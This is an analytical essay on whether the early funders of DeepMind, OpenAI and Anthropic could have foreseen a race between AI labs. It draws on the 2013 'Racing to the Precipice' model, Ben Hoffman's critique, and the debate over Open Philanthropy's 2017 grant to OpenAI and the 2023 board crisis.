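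It is harder to say whether Tallinn foresaw a race at that time. In an April 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he said Hassabis had planned for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead, then stop at some point and use up the lead by making its systems safer. Tallinn said the plan failed once OpenAI, and then Anthropic and xAI, were founded, because ideas and staff moved between the labs and none got far ahead.

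An investor who understood this plan could have seen that it would work only while nobody else was close, and might also have noticed that a lab with a spectacular lead gives other people a reason to start their own. But Tallinn described the plan some fifteen years later, when he knew how it had failed, and it may have been much vaguer at the time.

Elon Musk said in June 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. By then he had tried to buy the company and lost it to Google. Another online *Book review* of Mallaby's biography suggests that Musk may have helped to prompt Google's purchase by boasting about his stake to Google's co-founder Larry Page. Nobody could expect an investor to foresee that. But DeepMind had no product and needed a great deal of computing power. Anyone who wanted to keep it in careful hands should therefore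 have asked who would pay for it when the start-up money ran out, and the obvious answer was a very large technology company.

These investors might reply that hardly anyone in 2010 expected DeepMind to succeed. Hassabis used to tell investors that step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to use it to solve everything else. He recalled in a conversation reported by McDowell (2026) that people were "quite confused". If DeepMind had only a small chance of mattering, the chance that it would both matter and set off a dangerous race was smaller still, perhaps too small for a careful person to worry about.

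This excuse is worse than it looks. DeepMind could not make AI safer unless it succeeded, so a low chance of success reduces the expected benefit as well as the expected harm. Take the earlier example of a lab with a 90% chance of making AI a little safer and a 10% chance of speeding up a dangerous race, which had an expected value of −1.1. Suppose now that the lab has only a 5% chance of succeeding and otherwise changes nothing. The expected value of backing it becomes:

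0.05 × (−1.1) = −0.055

If DeepMind's success would do more harm than good, the investment was a bad one whether the chance of success was 1% or 100%, because a negative value multiplied by any positive probability is still negative. A funder who takes the good result seriously enough to pay for it has to take the bad result just as seriously. Much the same is true of an investor who wanted to get rich, since his profit also depended on DeepMind's success.

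### The first formal model of a race

From October 2013, about three months before Google bought DeepMind, funders could read a mathematical model of an AI race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

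A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster has become more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting corners until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

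*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams are completely safe if µ is at least *en*. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 1, for this case and for the case in which every team knows how capable all the others are.

| Teams | *e* = 1, capabilities unknown | *e* = 1, capabilities known to all | *e* = 0.5, capabilities unknown | *e* = 0.5, capabilities known to all |
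|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

Extra teams and more enmity between them usually make a disaster more likely, and so does knowing how the others are doing. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. But extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

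Thiel could not have read this in 2010, but OpenAI's funders could have. Tallinn was more likely than most investors to have known about it, because he supported the Oxford institute that published it. By 2018 he had given the institute more than $310,000, and he told Popular Science that it was "the most interesting place in the universe".

The model could not show whether funding OpenAI was a good idea, though. All its teams have the same motives, so it cannot show what happens when someone adds a team that cares more about safety than the rest. In the model, a team with no rivals also has no reason to cut corners, and a donor who thought Google would be careless even without rivals had grounds to ignore that result. The paper gave mixed advice on openness. It suggested sharing discoveries as one way to build trust, which lowers enmity, but it also warned that teams usually become more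 dangerous when they know more about each other's capabilities. Its clearest advice was to persuade teams to merge.

A donor might also have hoped that the labs would slow down voluntarily if the danger was great enough, since they would all suffer in a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses another model to argue that the players will keep racing, however large the shared catastrophe, if the winner gains a large enough advantage. That analysis came too late to count against anyone who gave money in 2015. It slightly helps their defense, because it describes the mistaken hope as still widely held ten years later, so even a careful donor could have shared it.

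### OpenAI, 2015 to 2017

OpenAI's donors cannot say that nobody had thought of competition, because the founders started the lab partly to compete with Google. In the terms of the 2013 model, they were adding a team *because* enmity was high. The donors might have overlooked how Google and others would respond to a new rival. Musk was in a good position to ask Page, then Google's chief executive. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Page was a guest at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, five months before OpenAI's launch.

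OpenAI's donors had a case for funding a second lab. If Google was going to build general AI anyway, and might be careless with it, a second lab gave the world some chance that a more careful developer would get there first. But in 2015 the donors could only guess how careless Google would be without a close rival and how careful OpenAI would stay once it had one, so they could not know whether that chance was worth the extra haste.

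OpenAI meant to publish its research so that everyone could use it. Within three weeks of the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander asked in an essay whether AI *should* be open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the three people behind the race model, wrote a paper on the strategic implications of openness. In April 2017, the blogger Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* cited both for more on why it might be extremely harmful to share a very destructive technology openly. A donor hardly needed an expert to see the basic risk, since published research helps careless people as much as careful ones.

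Hoffman's essay was the fullest early warning about OpenAI, and it appeared within weeks of Open Philanthropy's grant. He claimed that if anything could be done about the risk from superintelligent AI, OpenAI was making things worse. Nobody knew whether the research at DeepMind and OpenAI was on the path to superintelligence, so he argued separately for the case where it was and the case where it wasn't.

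Hoffman thought that if OpenAI's work was directly relevant to creating superintelligence, its existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. DeepMind had been far enough ahead that it could have stopped to check its work before doing anything dangerous, but it no longer could with a credible competitor close behind. However dangerous DeepMind was by itself, Hoffman thought competition would make it more dangerous.

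He also described how two well-meaning labs could push each other into danger. Each lab trusts itself more than it trusts the other. The first skips some precautions for fear that the second will release something unsafe. The second sees this, worries that the first will destroy the world, and rushes out a system that it thinks is probably safe. Because OpenAI published its results, people who cared less about safety than either lab could also join in.

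Hoffman worried mainly about a "fast takeoff", in which an AI starts to improve itself faster than people can keep up, leaving them one chance to get it right. He accepted that people might have plenty of time to correct mistakes if progress stayed gradual. A donor who expected gradual progress in 2017 therefore had reason to give this part of his case less weight.

The other possibility, which Hoffman thought more likely, was that the labs' methods would stall long before they produced superintelligence. In that case OpenAI would not be dangerous in itself, but it would draw money and people away from work on long-term AI safety. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy's grant was larger than its recent grants to MIRI and three other safety organisations combined, and that it would also take up Holden Karnofsky's time. Newcomers who wanted to work on AI safety would find a famous lab doing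 ordinary AI research before they found anyone working on the long-term problem.

Hoffman admitted that OpenAI employed people who were serious about safety, and named Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei as examples. He also thought that sharing ordinary AI research was a public service, provided it was nowhere near superintelligence. But he did not see why safety work and open research belonged in the same organisation. He had discussed this with many people who worried about AI, and said he had not found one who would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion.

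The replies to Hoffman's essay are as useful as the essay because they show what other informed people believed that month. One commenter said it was false that DeepMind and OpenAI were the only serious competitors. Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory were also serious competitors, Microsoft and Baidu probably were too, and all four were older than OpenAI. Hoffman conceded that he might have been misled about DeepMind's importance, but said that Open Philanthropy seemed to have the same impression. Another commenter, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was coming but thought OpenAI's part in it was tiny compared with AlphaGo's. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had alarmed governments and scientists across Asia by beating the Korean champion Lee Sedol.

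Other commenters thought OpenAI was already less open than its name suggested. Two of its leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had said they would not release dangerous work. Someone else said in favour of funding it that AI researchers would listen to safety warnings from a lab whose research they admired.

Hoffman's fears about a race look well founded now. OpenAI did become a close rival to DeepMind, and each has since hurried to keep up with the other. But anyone who accepted Hoffman's own odds in 2017 would have put the chance that the labs were on the path to superintelligence below 50%, and the chance that OpenAI would worsen a race even lower. That was still far more than a bare possibility, and for a harm of this size it was surely a serious chance. Open Philanthropy could not have read Hoffman's essay before making its grant, but almost nothing in it depended on private information.

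### Anthropic, 2021

When Anthropic raised its first money in May 2021, its backers had already seen OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, take Microsoft's money and, in June 2020, open its large language model GPT-3 to outside developers. OpenAI had clearly shown that a lab founded by people who talked about safety could turn into a business in a few years.

Remmelt Ellen, who has long been involved in AI safety work, thinks the record of Anthropic's founders should have deterred backers. Amodei had co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and had wanted OpenAI to make its language model bigger as fast as it could while holding back the release. In January 2020 he and several colleagues published a paper on "scaling laws", which showed how a model's performance improves with size, data and computing power. Most of Anthropic's founders worked on that paper. Ellen argues that anyone who wanted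 time for safety research would not have told competitors that making models bigger was the way to make progress.

Ellen lists three reasons that people at OpenAI gave for this work, and disputes them all. The first was that somebody else would soon have done it. He replies that Google's leaders did not fully commit to such models until ChatGPT frightened them. The second was that a lab in the lead could make the most powerful systems safe before releasing them, but OpenAI released GPT-3 sooner than Amodei wanted. The third was the "hardware overhang", the idea that if AI developed slowly, computer chips would pile up and allow a sudden, disruptive jump later. Ellen answers that chip makers respond to demand, so using more chips early leads them to make more.

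Ellen also sees a pattern in which founders express worries about safety and use them to recruit staff and raise money from people who share those worries. Then the lab needs far more computing power, turns to a very large company for it, and starts to behave like its rivals. This had happened at DeepMind and OpenAI before anyone invested in Anthropic.

Much of the evidence for this case was not available in 2021. Ellen says that his account is not balanced, and some of his best evidence comes from Karen Hao's later book about OpenAI or from Anthropic's later actions, such as its 2023 plan to raise money for a model ten times more capable than any then in use. He admits that he had thought of Amodei as a safety researcher for years and that the book surprised him. If a close and suspicious observer of the field didn't realise how much Amodei had done to scale up GPT, it is hard to insist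 that any careful investor would have.

But the papers on scaling laws and GPT-3 were public and had the founders' names on them, and the main investors had ties to OpenAI. Semafor reported that Tallinn met Amodei regularly while Amodei was at OpenAI and offered to pay for safety research there, although he never gave OpenAI any money. By Ellen's account, Dustin Moskovitz invested on the advice of Karnofsky, who had been on OpenAI's board. The investors could have found out most of what Ellen thinks they should have known.

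At least one person declined to invest in Anthropic because he saw the danger. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, says the company invited him to join its first funding round, which valued it at $1 billion. He refused because he did not want to signal that another AI lab was a good idea, or that its leaders were likely to be careful enough. He suspected that Anthropic was inviting people from the AI safety world partly to get such an endorsement. He had also considered whether it wanted them to keep watch over it, but small investors like him would have held their shares through a separate company, whose manager would have cast all the votes. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in Anthropic's favour.

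Dai seems to have first given these reasons in public in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. When someone later asked for proof that he had not just thought the shares were a poor investment, he could not point to anything earlier about the refusal itself. He explained that he had formed his opinion of Amodei from a private document about the power of scaling, which Amodei had shared before leaving OpenAI, and that he had felt it would be rude to discuss it publicly. That document was one of the things that led Dai to publish a complaint in 2019 about how much discussion of AI was happening in private. The complaint, made before the investment, gives some support to part of his account.

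Tallinn had the same worry but still invested. He has said that he hesitated because investing might signal approval, and that he discussed this in a call at about that time with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI. He did not say what they advised. In 2025, it was still not obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had declined. He told Hsu that he chose not to take a board seat because it would have interfered with his work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

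Dai and Tallinn therefore foresaw much the same danger but acted differently. They disagreed about what an investor should do about it, and in particular about how much an investor's endorsement of a lab mattered. One participant in the online discussion thought Dai could have bought shares and stated his objections in public. Another replied that this wouldn't work, because many of Anthropic's first employees joined because safety-minded people seemed to approve of it. They added that a shareholder who criticises a company is unlikely to be offered shares again, and that someone whose fortune depends on a lab will find it hard to argue for laws that would reduce its value. Tallinn accepted that pointing to sympathetic investors might have helped Anthropic with its early recruiting, but he wasn't sure that it had.

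Ellen suggested to Tallinn that an investor with doubts about a lab could publish them before investing, so that engineers thinking of working there could read them. If Tallinn had done this in 2021, we would also have a record of what he foresaw that did not rely on his memory. Tallinn remarked that investors hardly ever worry that a start-up might do more harm than good, and that this habit is the main reason so many of them dismiss the dangers of AI. If he is right, a venture capitalist who never considered the question was behaving normally. That helps explain the omission but does less to excuse it, because the founders of all three labs were saying openly that they wanted to build something enormously powerful.

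### One investment or a policy of investing

People often ask Tallinn why he invests in AI if he is afraid of it. He has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he thinks Moskovitz's is similar. He defends it partly by saying the labs would have raised the money anyway. He adds he can give away more when he is richer, and that AI safety most needs his money if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares should do best.

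He admits that the policy has a flaw. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if dangerous AI had arrived soon, the money would have come too late. The policy also works only if there are good ways to spend the proceeds. Dai says he doesn't regret missing an enormous profit, because he finds it hard to identify people he is confident wouldn't do more harm than good with the money. Tallinn has a similar worry but draws a different conclusion. He told Hsu that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that people can be much surer of having an effect on AI than of whether the effect will be good.

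Tallinn thinks critics are usually wrong to suggest that AI would have come much more slowly without him. But he conceded that their criticism is fair under functional decision theory, and gave Dai's refusal as an example. On this theory, an agent should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. One investor who fears AI and buys shares in a lab may change very little, but if all such investors do it, they may together fund the lab's first round and convince recruits that it is the responsible one.

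Dai did not want this support. He said the theory was in too poor a state for anyone to know how to apply it to people. People differ in their appetite for risk, their ethics and their trust in others, so the only people whose choices correlate with his might be copies of himself in other possible universes. He had relied on ordinary ethics and game theory. Another participant added that if someone cooperates only because she believes the theory, she can influence only other people who believe it. Tallinn answered that he had been using the term loosely, to mean that people should think about policies instead of single acts, and about how a policy would work for others like them. He counted Dai as someone like him.

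The loose version is enough for judging foreseeability. A funder in 2021 might have been right to say that her own cheque made no noticeable difference to the danger, but she could not say that of the general practice of worried people funding AI labs, which already had a record. Ellen thinks the funders should have agreed among themselves not to help start another such company. He accepts that they would have lost their influence over Anthropic and their returns, and that Anthropic's founders would have resented it.

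### Warnings that came true and warnings that did not

The race model, Hoffman's essay and Dai's refusal look damning together partly because people search for old warnings about a race once one has happened. If OpenAI had run out of money in 2018, hardly anyone would now quote Hoffman on arms races. People might instead credit him with foreseeing, in the other half of his essay, that OpenAI would waste money and talent that safety research needed. He had an argument for either result, so the half that came true is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems.

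Funders also heard forecasts that sounded absurd. The essay that first caught Tallinn's attention predicted that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years. A reasonable person reading that in 2007 could have dismissed the essay. Thiel feared that intelligent machines would arrive too slowly. This was also a forecast from a well-informed person, although nobody cites it as a warning.

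Many experts thought all of this was remote. In the discussion of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter reported that most machine-learning researchers regarded people who worried about superintelligence as "uneducated cranks addled by sci fi". A second commenter, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, disagreed that researchers were so contemptuous. He said his colleagues debated the problem over lunch and thought it would matter eventually, but couldn't imagine how their models, which had trouble following a simple conversation, would suddenly turn into a general intelligence. Forum comments are weak evidence about a profession, but Popular Science also found in 2018 that even some people concerned with AI safety thought it was too early to work on controlling superintelligent AI, because nobody understood what it would be like.

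Experts doubted that labs like DeepMind would get far, but their doubts excuse people who ignored AI much more than people who funded it. A funder who shared those doubts had no reason to expect her money to do much good either, and one who rejected them could hardly cite them to explain why she didn't foresee the harm.

Selection also affects Dai's case, because Anthropic became so valuable that people remember he turned it down. He is wary of most attempts to improve the world, and someone who expects nearly every project to backfire will be right about those that do. To tell whether he had insight into Anthropic, we would need to know how many good projects he has avoided. His specific reasons, such as the missing votes and what he had read of Amodei's views, are better evidence of insight than the refusal alone.

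One way to reduce the problem is to choose a set of documents without regard to what they predicted and read all of them. The replies to Hoffman are a small example. They come from readers of a blog about AI risk, who were more worried than the public, but several of the funders belonged to that world or took advice from people who did. Those readers disagreed sharply about whether OpenAI would do much to cause a race. Few of them disputed that a race was possible, and OpenAI's warmest defender among them thought the race had already begun. A donor with those connections in 2017 could therefore have foreseen a race between labs, but OpenAI's leading part in it was much more debatable.

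Some of the evidence does not depend on looking back for people who predicted correctly. OpenAI's founders gave competition with Google as their reason for starting the lab, and they did so before there was any outcome to explain. Tallinn's statement that Anthropic meant proliferation came later, but it makes him look worse, and people are less likely to invent memories that do that. No comparable evidence is known from 2010. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk had all heard that AI might be dangerous by the time they invested in DeepMind, but almost all the evidence that any of them expected a race between labs comes from what people said many years later.

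## Was the 2017 grant to OpenAI a bad decision?

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy published its reasons for granting OpenAI $30 million, which makes the grant the best-documented decision by any of the early funders. That spring, Hoffman described it as Open Philanthropy's largest grant ever and thought its purpose was to buy Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board.

### What Open Philanthropy hoped for

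OpenAI could spend the money however it liked. Open Philanthropy thought such general support would probably do some good, but it justified the grant mainly by the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for more research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend, and for careful study of future policy problems.

Open Philanthropy believed the leading industrial labs would be essential to making AI safe. It thought safety researchers would need somewhere to work, especially if industry pulled ahead of universities, and that a leading lab's support would make their field more respectable. It also expected people at these labs to help shape the policy debate if transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) seemed close.

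Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant separately, without predicting that transformative AI would come soon. It argued that if such AI did arrive within about 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risks. Even a small chance of steering such a lab could therefore justify a large grant. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred to be in a position to respond to many situations rather than bet on one line of research.

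People buy fire insurance for similar reasons. They don't expect a fire, but if one happens, the policy pays out when they most need the money. But the policy has to be in force when the fire starts. The grant lasted three years, and Open Philanthropy did not explain how it would keep its influence for the seventeen years after that.

### The risks it weighed and the one it left out

Open Philanthropy considered whether OpenAI's original plan to spread AI widely was dangerous. It thought the plan might turn out well, or badly if labs needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents and misuse. It listed Scott Alexander's essay on open AI among its sources, so it knew of his criticism. It added that OpenAI had since moved closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and that future disagreements would not surprise it. It also considered whether it was paying too large a share of OpenAI's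 costs, and decided that OpenAI had enough other funding.

Open Philanthropy did not discuss in the main text whether its money or its name might speed up AI development or make OpenAI and DeepMind compete harder, or what would happen if Karnofsky lost an important argument on the board. Its staff may have talked about these questions in private, since they wrote that it would be too difficult to communicate their full thinking. They may also have left them out to be tactful, because OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication. But Open Philanthropy saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading labs, so it would not have been hard to see that one might hurry the other.

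### Advisers and housemates

At the end of its account, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties could have affected how Open Philanthropy decided which labs were the leading ones. It said it had relied largely on its technical advisers for that judgment, and at least two of them worked for a lab it chose. Even if those advisers were honest, Open Philanthropy had reason to seek another opinion. It did consult other safety organisations and AI labs, but it did not report what they said or whether any of them objected.

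Personal ties can also be useful. Karnofsky probably understood Amodei's and Christiano's worries about AI better than most donors could have. Those worries were good evidence that OpenAI employed people who cared about safety, but much weaker evidence of how its leaders would behave once the lab needed billions of dollars.

The same ties helped to end Karnofsky's time on the board. Daniela, by then his wife, co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and he left OpenAI's board that year, citing a potential conflict of interest. Nobody could have predicted Anthropic in 2017, but a director with family connections to a senior researcher was always likely to face some conflict eventually.

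### The review that nobody has seen

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing the risks of AI, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. These questions are valuable because Open Philanthropy chose them before it knew the answers, while a critic who invents a test today may unconsciously pick one that OpenAI has already failed.

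On 4 July 2022, Magnuson asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone had seen the thorough review of the grant that Open Philanthropy had promised (*Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*). (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, and many people who worry about AI belong to it.) Nobody pointed to one, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published one since. It had promised to do a review, but not to publish it.

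Magnuson noticed that Open Philanthropy had made no further grants to OpenAI and guessed that it had not found the lab to be a positive force. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested instead that another donation would have achieved less because OpenAI could raise money elsewhere once it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Without the review, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, or what Open Philanthropy learned from three years inside the lab.

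### Verdicts before the board crisis

People disagreed about the grant as soon as they heard of it. One commenter in 2017, using a rough estimate that OpenAI cost $9 million a year to run, thought the money could determine whether it survived. The commenter also saw the board seat as a sensible safeguard for a donor who was unsure whether OpenAI would help or harm. Someone else replied that people were troubled by the idea that having Karnofsky on the board was worth millions of dollars of charitable money, not by the safeguard itself.

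Some people who distrusted OpenAI came to approve of the grant. One recalled in 2021 that they first took the news for a poor April Fools' joke, because OpenAI seemed so clearly bad. After the shock wore off, they decided that a chance to steer OpenAI was worth a lot and that $30 million would not speed it up greatly. This recollection came four years after the grant and may be too neat.

In *Holden Karnofsky*, a podcast interview published in January 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about giving that might backfire, and Karnofsky defended the grant. He said he did not want to harm people by acting on a mistaken theory when "a little bit more homework" would have revealed the mistake. Open Philanthropy tried to study the dangers of a big decision until further study would add little, and then went ahead if the benefits still seemed greater. This fairly demanding standard judges a decision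 by what the funder knew or could have learned before making it.

Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents, and that it probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also distinguished the lab from the grant. Much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

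The sentence in which Karnofsky compares this grant with Open Philanthropy's others is garbled in the published transcript, so it is not reliable evidence of how he ranked them. Nick Laing, a forum user who read his answer that July, concluded that Karnofsky was very unsure whether the grant had done good. Karnofsky's clearer remarks are more favourable than Laing's conclusion. He called OpenAI's overall effect "highly debatable" but did not accept that it was a negative force.

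In 2017, Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to OpenAI in case transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Karnofsky's 2023 account of the benefits was narrower, emphasising a few years of help with governance at a crucial early stage. He may always have wanted both, but a few years on the board was much easier to achieve.

In the interview with Patel, Karnofsky described his job as trying ten things, nine of which might "fail embarrassingly", in the hope that one would succeed enough to make up for the rest. This works well when failures only waste money. Suppose ten grants cost 1 each, nine achieve nothing and the other produces a benefit of 50. The funder comes out 40 ahead. But if one of the nine failures also does 60 of harm, the funder ends up 20 behind. Karnofsky did say that Open Philanthropy was a little conservative about harmful effects. For a grant to a leading AI lab, that caution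 matters more than the number of long shots a funder backs.

In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (July 2023), Remmelt Ellen asked forum users to consider what would have happened without such funding. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that the OpenAI grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. He thought the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and had led it to put more emphasis on alignment, for a fairly small sum. He thought the main drawback was an implied endorsement, which might have drawn effective altruists to work there, though he guessed that this too had been good overall.

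Laing objected that Greenblatt, like Open Philanthropy, had left out acceleration. He wrote that even a 0.001% contribution to a dangerous race might outweigh the good. Greenblatt replied that he would gladly accept a 0.001% faster race in return for an OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but that the speed-up was probably far larger than 0.001%. Laing liked the argument. His instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus did good, but he said a decent counterargument could change his mind.

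These positions are compatible. Someone could accept a 0.001% speed-up in exchange for 5% more focus, but refuse a speed-up 100 times larger. Neither side had good evidence of how much the grant had sped up OpenAI or how much it had changed OpenAI's priorities, so neither could say which trade-off Open Philanthropy had made.

News about OpenAI also affected people's judgments of the grant. On the day of that exchange, OpenAI announced that it would devote 20% of its computing power to aligning superintelligence, and a forum user concluded that the grant seemed to have been worthwhile. In November, Will Aldred pointed out that OpenAI had promised only 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years. He noted that the computing power used to train AI was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew that fast, it would be 4.2⁴ ≈ 311 times as large by 2027,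 and the promised amount would be about 0.06% of it.

### November 2023

Four members of OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. One of them was Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who had joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. Some observers have guessed that he recommended her. But forum users believed that Open Philanthropy no longer had any formal claim to a seat, so the link between the grant and her vote is indirect.

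Toner later said all four had concluded they could not believe what Altman told them, according to Fortune (2024). She said he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-published a paper that October. The paper compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

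If Toner's account is right, the 2017 plan had a weakness, because a director can vote but gets most of her information about a company from the people who run it. Open Philanthropy had described OpenAI's leaders as highly aligned with its own values, and the partnership depended on their staying aligned.

Altman was back within a week. Only one member of the board that fired him, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy.

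Forum users argued about the grant while this was going on, and it is not always clear which decision they were judging. One felt "a sense of doom" about how "this decision" would play out, and saw a substantial chance that it would prove a terrible blunder and some chance that it would be among the best decisions ever made. Another asked whether that meant paying for the board seat or using the seat to remove Altman. The distinction matters because paying for the seat may have been sensible even if using it to remove Altman was a mistake.

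On 18 November, the day after Altman was fired and before the outcome was known, one supporter commented that they still considered the attempt to gain influence a good bet. They also worried that Altman would start a less careful lab, or return to OpenAI and get rid of the safety-minded directors. He did return, and Toner soon left the board. The supporter had allowed for this possibility and still favoured seeking influence, so the fact that it happened is not much of a reason to abandon that view.

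After Altman's return, one forum user thought the directors had been broadly right but called the result disappointing, because OpenAI was no more tied to its non-profit goals than before and its staff now distrusted people who worked on AI safety. Another user asked whether effective altruists had given Altman money and credibility without enough reason to trust him. That criticism applies to the grant itself and would be just as serious if the directors had won.

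### Fowler and Shlegeris

In 2024 Stephen Fowler argued online that the grant was already plainly bad when Open Philanthropy made it. He wrote that OpenAI was putting new capabilities ahead of safety, and that anyone should have expected this because people and companies rarely turn down enormous profits and power. He also wanted everyone involved in recommending the grant to lose any say in AI safety decisions, which is a separate question from whether the grant was bad.

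Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that OpenAI being bad would not prove that the grant was bad. Open Philanthropy had paid for a partnership with OpenAI, not to speed it up, so a critic would have to show that the partnership was not worth having.

Fowler then argued more specifically that the grant had done little for OpenAI's governance, since the board had failed to remove Altman. He said it had helped OpenAI look safer than it was and had probably led people to take jobs there. The money might also have sped up an organisation that was openly trying to build general AI. He cited OpenAI's spending of $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses. That implies total expenses of about $32 million, of which Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third. By his estimate, the whole grant could have paid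 for an organisation the size of MIRI for roughly a decade.

He also accused Open Philanthropy of taking the open release of general AI too seriously. He withdrew the accusation when someone quoted Open Philanthropy's earlier doubts about OpenAI's original plan.

Shlegeris thought this was far from enough to show that the grant had been *obviously* bad. He pointed out that after the board fired Altman, prediction market bettors thought he might well not return. If he hadn't, Fowler would presumably not have called the effect on governance underwhelming. Fowler said this had changed his view slightly, but that Open Philanthropy had known OpenAI far better than the average bettor did.

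The markets suggest that the board's attempt could have gone either way, so its failure is poor evidence that the 2017 grant was a mistake. They don't show how likely it seemed in 2017 that safety-minded directors would ever be in a position to make such an attempt.

Another participant objected to Shlegeris's reply because Open Philanthropy had written that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership. Unless Open Philanthropy was only being polite, it did think that helping OpenAI do more was good, and that belief needed defending.

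One commenter suggested a test of Fowler's argument. If everyone should have expected OpenAI to neglect safety, people should have said so at the time. But the commenter, who was new to the field in 2017, also remembered assuming that more experienced people had good private reasons for things that looked strange. If other newcomers assumed the same, the scarcity of public protest in 2017 is only weak evidence that informed people approved.

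Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that he had argued publicly since 2018 against the "inside game", the strategy of making labs safer by working with them or inside them. He said he had predicted that the labs' incentives would defeat it and that conflicts of interest would do wider damage. He did not link to his old comments, but he was confident that almost anyone he had discussed the subject with at the labs would confirm his account.

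Habryka gave his warning in 2018, so Open Philanthropy could not have heeded it in March 2017. His prediction was also about a whole strategy, not this one grant. But the reasons behind it were available earlier. Anyone could see in 2017 that a successful AI lab might make a fortune, and Open Philanthropy had listed its own conflicts of interest.

### Judged on the 2017 record

It was reasonable to want influence over OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI was a non-profit, and charities that worry about AI seldom get a chance at a seat on a leading lab's board. The argument about size did not depend on predicting when transformative AI would arrive. The published warnings about races and openness gave reasons to worry about OpenAI, but they did not show that staying away would make it safer.

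Open Philanthropy could have taken the more cautious option of funding only safety research. OpenAI had first approached it about money for that research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger grant. Funding the research alone would have been less of an endorsement of OpenAI's other work, but OpenAI could have moved its own money to that work and might not have offered a board seat.

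Someone who later discussed the arrangement with Karnofsky wrote that Altman would have loved Open Philanthropy to join, but that there were "no worries if not". If OpenAI did not badly need the money, Open Philanthropy may not have been able to demand better terms, such as a lasting right to name a director. Its published account does not mention asking for any.

A rough calculation shows why the missing risk matters. Let the partnership be worth 100 if it makes OpenAI safer at a decisive moment, and let *p* be the chance that it does. Suppose also that the money and endorsement do 5 of harm by speeding up AI, whether or not the partnership works. Leaving aside the $30 million itself, the expected value of the grant is:

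100*p* − 5

The grant is worth making only if *p* is above 5%. At 10% its value is 5, and at 2% it is −3. These numbers are invented, but a careful person in 2017 could have defended either estimate of *p*. If the funder forgets the harm, the grant looks worthwhile whenever *p* is above zero, so it seems not to matter whether *p* is 2% or 10%.

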